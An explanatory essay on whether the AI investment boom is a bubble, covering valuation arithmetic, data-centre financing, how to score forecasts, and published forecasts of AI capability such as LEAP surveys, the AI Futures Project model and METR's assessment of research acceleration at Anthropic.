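# Is There an AI Bubble? How to Judge the Forecasts of AI Progress behind the Investment Boom

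## What an AI bubble would be, and which expectations decide it

An AI bubble would be a period in which AI companies' share prices, or the amounts these companies invest, are well above what reasonable forecasts of future profit can justify at the time. Economists and investors disagree about whether the boom of the mid-2020s is one. According to The Week's *The AI bubble*, AI-linked companies have gained about $27 trillion in stock-market value since OpenAI launched ChatGPT four years ago, and they now make up around 30% of all US stocks by value.

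The words "at the time" matter in that definition because an investor can pay a fair price for a risky venture and still lose the money. Academic definitions are similar but not uniform. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025), a review of 122 papers from eleven research areas, found that the most common definition is a gap between an asset's price and the present value of the cash it can be expected to pay. Present value is what a future payment is worth today, given what the money could earn elsewhere. *Bubbles* (Brunnermeier, 2008) adds that owners hold the overpriced asset because they believe they can resell it for even more.

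### The companies and the flow of money

The Week sets out the AI industry as a five-layer cake, a description it takes from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. The bottom layer is electricity. The second is chips. Nvidia designs about 80% of those used for AI, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them. The third is data centres. Most belong to or serve the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle), while smaller "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave specialise in renting out AI computing power. The fourth is AI models, the most capable of which come from frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The top layer is the software through which people use the models.

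Money from customers moves down the layers of the cake. A law firm pays Anthropic for its model Claude, Anthropic pays a cloud company for computing, the cloud company buys chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia pays TSMC. So far, most of the profit has gone to companies near the bottom. Nvidia made over $120 billion last year, according to The Week, whereas Anthropic is either barely profitable or losing a lot of money, depending on the accounting measure. But a chipmaker books a sale when it delivers the chips, which can be years before end customers have paid enough to cover the cost of those chips. Nvidia's profits are therefore good evidence of what hyperscalers expect, but much weaker evidence of what end customers such as law firms will pay.

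Circular financing, in which AI companies invest in or lend to the firms that then buy their products, also makes it harder to judge whether there is a bubble. The Week cites an estimate by the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, that over half of the investment AI firms received from 2021 to 2025 came from other AI companies.

AI shares have fallen sharply since early October 2026, although the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, closed on 4 December still up 6.6% for the year, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026). Alphabet and Amazon have nevertheless signalled that their capital expenditure (capex, the money a firm spends on long-lived assets such as data centres) will rise again in 2027, as Mint's *AI stocks look cheap, but skeptics say it’s a mirage* reports, even though the hyperscalers'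 spending now exceeds the cash their businesses generate. OpenAI's revenue is growing fast, but not as fast as it planned. Its annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Borrowing has also become more expensive. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) gives the yield on ten-year US government debt as 5.01%, with the central bank likely to raise its main interest rate next week.

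### Four claims under one name

People who say "AI bubble" may mean that share prices are too high, that companies are building too much, that the financing is fragile, or that prices will crash. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. In a briefing, Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, treats share values, AI spending and fragile financing as separate channels through which a reversal would hurt the economy.

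Economic theorists typically define a bubble as a price objectively too high for the asset's intrinsic worth, not as an episode of boom and bust, according to an article from the Chicago Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank. A company can be overpriced in this sense even if it builds nothing and owes nothing. It can also stop being overpriced without a crash. For example, if a share costs 33 times its annual cash payout and ought to cost 20 times, ten years of a flat price and 5% annual payout growth would bring the ratio down to about 20, though the owners would earn poor returns over that decade.

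Data centres can be overbuilt even while shares look cheap. Andy DeVries of the research firm CreditSights, whose figures Mint reports, estimates from utility companies' announcements that data-centre operators have committed to 171 gigawatts of new capacity, against 83 gigawatts of additional AI demand expected by 2030. The two figures do not cover quite the same period, so the surplus may be smaller than it looks. Yet Nvidia trades at only 9.8 times its forecast earnings for the coming year, down from 25 in January. That low multiple is less reassuring than it seems, because the forecast earnings come from the construction that DeVries thinks is excessive. If Nvidia's earnings were half the forecast, today's price would be nearly 20 times earnings.

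Overbuilding does not prove that anyone was irrational, either. The portfolio manager and former finance professor Owen Lamont writes in *We are Not in an AI Bubble* that "overbuilding" is not a synonym for "bubble". According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who said 'no bubble' just sounded the alarm*, Lamont has long called the hyperscalers' spending a "rational gamble", like drilling for oil. For example, a project might cost $30 billion and have a 40% chance of being worth $100 billion and a 60% chance of being worth nothing. Its expected value is $40 billion, so it is worth attempting even though it will probably fail. An industry full of such projects would leave many empty buildings. This defence works only if the 40% was a reasonable estimate, so it depends on the quality of the forecasts.

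Whether the financing is fragile depends on who owes what to whom. If a company pays cash for a $10 billion data centre whose value then falls by a quarter, the company loses $2.5 billion and no lender loses anything. If it borrowed $8 billion of the price with only the building as collateral, the same fall wipes out the owner's stake and leaves the lenders $0.5 billion short. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes a shift in this direction, towards leases, joint ventures and separate companies set up to own a single project. Debt on the buildings can then be high while the hyperscaler's own reported debt stays low.

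Such arrangements can fail even if demand for AI matches the forecasts, since the owner of a data centre that waits two years for a power connection still owes interest. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) describes the worry shifting during the year from whether demand is real to whether companies can afford to borrow and build enough to meet it. It is unclear how serious the danger is. In January, BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but noted that share prices had run far ahead of the pricing of debt. CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* quotes Van Nieuwerburgh, who wrote in September that distress was not necessarily imminent but that there was "meaningful downside risk" if expectations changed.

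The claim that prices will crash is the most demanding of the four. Eugene Fama included it in his definition of a bubble, an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and concluded that nobody had shown that such bubbles exist. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood et al., 2019) tested this on US industries from 1926 to 2014 and on foreign sectors from 1985. Fama was right that returns after a sharp rise in an industry's shares were not unusually low on average, but the chance of a crash was substantially higher. Both can be true if some booms collapse and others continue, so an investor who sells after every steep rise avoids the crashes but misses the gains. Prices can also crash without a bubble, because a rise in interest rates can pull down prices that were fair.

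### From capability to price

Most of the argument is about forecasts that depend on one another. What AI can do affects how many people and firms use it, use brings in revenue, revenue less costs leaves profit, and expected profit supports the share price. The forecasts in the table below are invented examples of checkable forecasts. The present-day figures beside them come from The Week, The Brussels Times, Lichtenberg and La Nación.

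| Link | What a forecast of it looks like | Why the next link may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | By December 2027 an AI will complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a skilled person a week | Many customers may have no use for the extra ability |
| Adoption | By October 2027, 40% of US businesses will use AI (25% did in October 2026) | Users may pick cheap or free models |
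| Revenue | OpenAI's annualised revenue will pass $80 billion by the end of 2027 (about $50 billion in November 2026) | Spending on computing may grow as fast as sales |
| Profit | Earnings of S&P 500 companies will grow 15% a year for five years (analysts expected 20.2% in June 2026) | Investors may have paid for that growth already, or interest rates may rise |
| Price | The S&P 500 will end 2027 above 8,000 (7,297 on 4 December 2026) | |

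People who follow AI research can easily miss the first break in the chain, which is that a forecaster can be right about every benchmark and still be wrong about how much money AI will make. The Week points out that Meta's popular assistant, Muse, runs well on a relatively basic model and that companies can adapt Chinese models for free. If such models are good enough, better ones would be worth less to the labs that build them than their abilities suggest, though customers might gain a great deal.

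Small disappointments also multiply along the chain. Suppose investors expect a lab to have 10 million business customers paying $10,000 a year each, for revenue of $100 billion, and to keep 30% of it as profit. If the lab pays out all $30 billion and investors value it at 25 times the payout, it is worth $750 billion. If the number of customers, the price each pays and the profit margin all come in 20% below forecast, revenue is $64 billion, profit is about $15.4 billion and the value, at the same multiple, is $384 billion. The lab is then worth almost half as much as investors expected, and its value would fall further if they also lowered their expectations of growth.

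### What a percentage point of growth is worth

The multiple of 25 is itself a forecast in disguise. Suppose a share will pay its owner an amount D next year, that the payout grows at a constant rate g for ever, and that investors require a yearly return r for holding it. Next year's payout is worth D/(1 + r) today, the following year's is worth D(1 + g)/(1 + r)², and so on. Each term is the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r), and as long as g is smaller than r the endless sum comes to a short formula:

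price = next year's payout / (required return − growth)

If investors require a 9% return and expect payouts to grow by 4% a year, the price is 1/(0.09 − 0.04), or 20 times next year's payout. With expected growth of 5% the price is 25 times the payout, and with 6% it is 33 times. Two extra percentage points of growth therefore raise the price by two thirds, although no investor could detect that difference in a few years of company accounts. Each extra point also raises the price by more as growth approaches the required return, which is partly why shares that depend on distant growth swing so much on modest news.

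The price is as sensitive to the required return as it is to expected growth. If growth stays at 6% and investors start to demand 10% instead of 9%, the price falls by a quarter, from 33 times the payout to 25 times, even if nobody's view of AI has changed. Ten-year government debt pays about 5%, so a required return of 9% includes about four percentage points for taking risk. When AI shares fall while interest rates are rising, the fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that investors expect less of the technology.

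No company can grow faster than the required return for ever, so the formula doesn't work for a lab whose sales double every year. Analysts instead forecast the early years one by one and apply the formula only once growth has settled. The forecasts for those early years also have a large effect on the valuation. Lichtenberg reports Lamont's calculation that since 1985 analysts have on average predicted earnings growth of 13% a year for the S&P 500, while actual growth was closer to 7%. Lamont also calculates that their long-term forecast had reached 20.2% by June 2026, above the peak of 2000. Growth of 20.2% a year for five years multiplies earnings by 2.5, while growth of 7% multiplies them by 1.4. If investors paid for the first and got the second, earnings would end up 44% below what they had paid for, with the multiple unchanged.

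### How to judge a forecast

Surveys of forecasters usually report a median, the middle answer when the answers are put in order. If five people expect some milestone in 2028, 2029, 2031, 2035 and 2060, the median is 2031, but the 2060 answer pulls the mean to between 2036 and 2037. A single forecaster can also give a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The median can be badly misleading for valuing an investment. The $30 billion project described earlier has a median value of zero and an expected value of $40 billion, and a sensible buyer would base the price on the expected value. Similarly, an investor may think transformative AI is unlikely within five years and still pay a good deal for the chance of it.

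Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Warnings of market crashes are an example of poor calibration. McGeever (2026), in *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?*, describes a study by academics from Cambridge University and London Business School, who used language models to analyse 795,964 articles from The Economist over 170 years. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, but such collapses followed only about 5.7% of the time.

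The Brier score measures errors of this kind. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 20% scores 0.04 when no crash comes and 0.64 when one does. If crashes occur 5.7% of the time, always saying 20% averages 0.074, and always saying 5.7% averages 0.054. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If the score used the absolute difference instead of the squared one, the best strategy for a rare event would be to always say 0%.

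A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who put the probability at 5.7% every month for 170 years would be perfectly calibrated but would never tell an investor when to worry. The press exaggerated, but its warnings were more helpful in this respect. McGeever reports that unusually intense warnings usually preceded lower returns, particularly on the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, though the long slump after 2000 probably explains part of this.

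One outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong, unless the forecaster said 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a crash and none comes, the result is the one the forecaster considered more likely. If the true chance were 20% in every half-year, independent of the others, five half-years would still pass without a crash about a third of the time. The chance of an unbroken run without a crash would fall below 5% only after fourteen half-years, or seven years. Some claims cannot be scored at all. The same study put the probability that the US market was in a bubble at the end of September 2026 at up to 97%. No later event will show whether that figure was right, because a fairly priced market can crash and an overpriced one can return to fair value gradually.

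## Gathering the forecasts of AI capability

Published forecasts of when AI will be able to do most of what skilled people do range from early 2027 to the second half of the century. Forecasters arrive at these dates in different ways. Expert panels collect dates and probabilities from researchers, economists and industry figures, and report the median. Superforecasters, who have proved accurate in forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions but may know much less about AI. Other forecasters fit a line to past results on some measure of ability and extend it. Some build explicit models of what drives the trend, so that anyone who disagrees with an assumption can change it and see how far the date moves. Leaders of frontier labs also give dates. They have seen unreleased models, but they are also raising money from investors.

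### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It set up the panel because little work had systematically mapped what experts and the public believe about AI, according to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive.

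The term has no agreed meaning, so the institute defined it. The system must be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median probability given to that assumption was 80% in both groups. On the same assumption, experts saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

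Multiplying the two answers gives an investor the experts' overall probability of AGI: 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The probability reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the headline date of 2050. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions can come from different people.

LEAP also asked about a much nearer milestone, based on the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median expert expected an AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. For the end of 2026, experts, superforecasters and the public expected horizons of 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours respectively,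 up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Extrapolation gives a much earlier date for the eight-hour milestone. METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months, while *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings. From May 2026, that would take until about February 2027 at the slower rate and about October 2026 at the faster one. Many panelists probably answered before METR published the Mythos result, but that explains only part of the gap. Even from 1.5 hours in April, time horizons that double every seven months would reach eight hours in September 2027, more than two years before the experts' median.

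The institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 to see how opinion had moved. The question uses Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their impact on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average level expected for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The shifts were modest, and about three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Experts now see a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity.

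LEAP has published two later waves, but neither updates the AGI dates, so the 2050 and 2047 medians are about seven months old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers wave 9, on catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers wave 10, on benefits.

Forecasters also disagree more widely than the medians show. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in wave 4, at the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of the problems in a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the median expert's 33% almost immediately.

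*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) also criticizes the wording of an earlier LEAP question, which offered three scenarios for 2030, the slowest of which the critic considered close to AGI already. The question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, not how likely each scenario was. A forecast that 70% of the panel will choose a scenario doesn't mean the scenario has a 70% chance of happening. The AGI question in wave 8 does ask for a probability, but the panel's opinion still decides the outcome. If AGI arrived in 2040 and the panel took three years to agree that it had, the correct answer would be 2043.

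### A model of automated coding

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower event, the arrival of an Automated Coder. This is an AI good enough at coding that a leading lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead published a new version of their model, with three ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive.

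Their favourite uses the coding speed-up, the factor by which AI accelerates software engineers' work at the labs. A speed-up of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that grows is the speed-up minus one. If that quantity doubles at a steady rate, the wait is:

months to target = doubling time × log₂[(target − 1) / (speed-up today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2x today, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x. The doubling time applies to the speed-up minus one, which must rise from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from mid-August 2026, these estimates put the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

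The table shows what happens when the inputs change.

| Speed-up today | Doubling time | Target | Doublings | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
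| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 4.2 | 42 | February 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.2x | 10 months | 32x | 7.3 | 73 | September 2032 |

The wait depends much more on the doubling time than on the target. It is proportional to the doubling time, whereas raising the target from 20x to 32x, the median in the group's full model, adds only four months.

The evidence for the doubling time is weak. It comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI sped up their own work. Their answers rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which, taken literally, means the speed-up minus one doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos, the model staff were using by then, was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought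 progress was slower. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate the speed-up minus one by the same factor, the forecast's starting point is wrong but the doubling time is unaffected. The problem is more serious if the exaggeration is growing, for instance because staff are increasingly excited about their own product.

The low starting values in the table, 1.04x and 1.2x, come from METR's experiments with software developers. In early 2025 METR found that tasks took developers 19% longer with AI. Later results pointed to a modest speed-up, but METR (2026) called its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably measure the time of developers who ran several AI agents at once. Developers who expected AI to help them a lot were also less willing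 to join a study in which they might have to work without it. These problems probably make the measured speed-up too low.

In a second method, the forecasters fit a curve linking model capability to the leading AI company's revenue, then guess how large that revenue would be when the Automated Coder arrives. The third method extrapolates METR's time horizon, as the group's earlier model did, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. Task lengths of one month and ten years are both defensible, and they are about seven doublings apart. Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will get faster.

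Each of the three forecasters weighted the methods separately and then adjusted the result by judgement. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that all three methods gave him similar dates, though they are not fully independent, since one person chose the inputs to all three. Lifland moved the date later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead found this overconfident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%.

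### What lab leaders say

Anthropic has given unusually early dates. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, recounts this forecast and is sceptical of the date. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has since put a 60% chance on an AI being able to create its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, according to Faster, Please!'s *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI*. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

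OpenAI's date is a target, and companies usually set targets they hope to meet rather than ones they are equally likely to hit or miss. Clark's 60% is more informative because it leaves a 40% chance of being wrong. All of these statements also come from people whose companies need investors to believe in rapid progress. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing shows this dependence clearly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that AI that builds better AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build it.

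### How fast models are improving now

Outsiders can check part of this against public models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and fits a straight line through the scores of models that set a record when they came out. By this measure, the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the earlier trend, for models without this ability, was 6 points a year.

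The fitted line ends in June 2026, so later models are a fair test of it. Extended to 12 November, it predicts a score of 168, with a 90% interval for the next record model of about 164 to 174. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. At 14 points a year, the best score would not have reached 174 until April 2027. One model at the edge of the interval is weak evidence that the trend has changed, because about one in twenty should score above the interval by chance.

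Past data are also consistent with different forecasts. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had accelerated. It found that one straight line for older models and a steeper one for reasoning models described the data best, but several curves that bend steadily upwards fitted any single measure about as well. Two straight lines imply that the acceleration happened once and is over, while a curve implies that it will continue. The best score would rise by 28 points in two years at today's trend, and by 56 if the pace doubled immediately.

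### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, provides evidence that the pace has doubled at one company. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

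The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The newer unreleased models matter to this result because they make it harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

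METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's best guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but it considers this number very uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

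Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own productivity. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express reports. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In an earlier survey, published in May, METR (2026) also distinguished the speed of work from its value. People may use AI to rush through tasks that were never worth doing by hand, which raises their speed far more than their useful output. These weaknesses matter for forecasts, because putting 12x into the coding formula, with a target of 20x and a five-month doubling time, would place the Automated Coder only four months away.

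Readers cannot fully check the report because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index relies on tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also mention disagreement within METR's team. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted many of the conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research. He defended the redactions as protecting commercial secrets and denying rivals a road map.

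METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, and it takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That is reason not to dismiss the claims of acceleration as mere promotion before a share sale.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the evidence showed that the company had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not because of what it has observed from current ones. This statement is partly a forecast, so it is not a second measurement that confirms METR's.

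### Why the dates differ

| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (March 2025) | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, simple model | Automated Coder | May 2028 |
| Clark | AI creates its successor without human help | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Halstead | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| LEAP experts | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | 2030 |
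| LEAP superforecasters | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

Some of the spread in the forecasts comes from different definitions. An Automated Coder has to replace the programmers at one lab, whereas LEAP's AGI has to beat a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, from tax law to school counselling, at a limited cost. A single occupation that AI can't do well enough would therefore delay LEAP's AGI. Wording alone can move dates by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2047 when asked about tasks, and by 2116 when asked about occupations.

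The conditions attached to forecasts explain more of the difference between them. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. That assumption may fail, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a slowdown in September 2026. Suppose the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 is 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and that a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening. The overall probability is then 50% (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2). An investor needs the 50% figure, because a data centre can't earn revenue from a capability that isn't available yet, whether regulation or technical difficulty caused the delay.

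Differences in definitions and conditions do not fully explain why forecasts disagree. Experts and extrapolators differed by years on when AI would reach the eight-hour milestone, even though METR's benchmark defines it for both. The deeper disagreement is about bottlenecks, the parts of the work that stay slow when everything else speeds up.

Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding 20 times faster, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5/20, or 0.525 of a day, and the researcher is only 1.9 times as fast. Infinitely fast coding would raise this to 2. On this view, even an Automated Coder would at most double the pace of research until AI could do the rest of the job.

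Anthropic's output suggests that the limit may not be so strict. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if each line is as useful as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' total output. Colleagues at METR disagree. One commenter on Kwa's essay suggests that when code is easier to produce, a company can test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often, in which case eight times the code could produce a much smaller gain in research.

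METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that, if there are no bottlenecks, Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and will plausibly be close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

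### The case for slower progress

People who expect slower progress often accept the benchmark trends. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. Epoch AI compares his forecast with Lifland's much earlier one and attributes a crucial part of the difference to disagreement over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. If AI can score highly on benchmarks and still be unable to do most of a job, a forecaster can predict every score correctly and still expect AGI in the 2050s. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 essay from Second Thoughts, notes that language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test by 2018 but were useless for most tasks. It argues that METR's time-horizon study provides little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

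Software may also be unrepresentative of other fields. Programs are easy to test, so it is easy to train and grade an AI on them, and labs have concentrated on coding. *METR Time Horizons* raises the possibility that the fast trend is partly an artefact of measuring only coding tasks. This is a problem for anyone who extends a coding trend to all office work, but less of a problem for a forecast of the Automated Coder, which needs only coding.

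A separate argument for expecting slower progress is the cost of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This training drove much of the improvement in reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that labs had scaled it up about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started from almost nothing. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million, which no company could pay, so progress that relied on scaling up this training should slow down.

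No such slowdown had appeared by the autumn of 2026. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. This counts against a prediction that progress would slow within the year, but less against Ord's reasoning about costs, since better algorithms may have postponed the limit without removing it. Erdil's argument is harder to test with this evidence because it concerns work that benchmarks leave out. Measures of paid use, such as how many whole jobs firms hand over to AI and what they pay for them, would test it more directly than another record benchmark score.

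## Checking how past forecasts turned out

Most of the dates in the previous section are too far off to check yet, but many of the same forecasters also made predictions about 2025 and 2026. On the whole, they underestimated AI's scores on difficult tests and the revenue of the frontier labs. They overestimated how much AI would speed up research and how much the public would worry about it. Wall Street analysts underestimated the hyperscalers' capex by a wide margin.

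### How to score a forecast

To score a forecast fairly, someone has to write down in advance what will count as success, by what date and who will decide. Otherwise the forecaster can grade it too generously afterwards. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 predictions that the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has made and graded since 2018. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. In 2021 the report's editors predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best model's 90.88% accuracy with a tenth of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The closest model reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, but the editors still counted the prediction as a hit.

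These predictions also came without probabilities, so the hit rate of 48% is hard to interpret. An author can raise it by choosing safer predictions, such as the one that Nvidia's rivals would fail to dent its position, which was a hit in 2025. A forecaster who gives probabilities can't gain this way, because the score depends on the probability they gave to what actually happened.

A score also needs something to compare it with. The usual comparison is a simple rule that requires no judgement, such as "nothing will change" or "the recent trend will continue":

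skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / rule's error)

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 50%, up 10 points in a year. A forecaster predicts 75% for next year and the result is 65%, an error of 10 points. Assuming no change would have given an error of 15 points, so the forecaster's skill against that rule is 0.33. But extending the trend would have given 60%, an error of 5 points, so the forecaster did worse than that rule and the skill against it is −1.

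Finally, people who volunteer for a survey about AI progress tend to expect a lot of it, so their median forecast does not represent investors or economists.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics and tried to change one another's minds, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

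Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of the 38 questions were about what AI would be able to do. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
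| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

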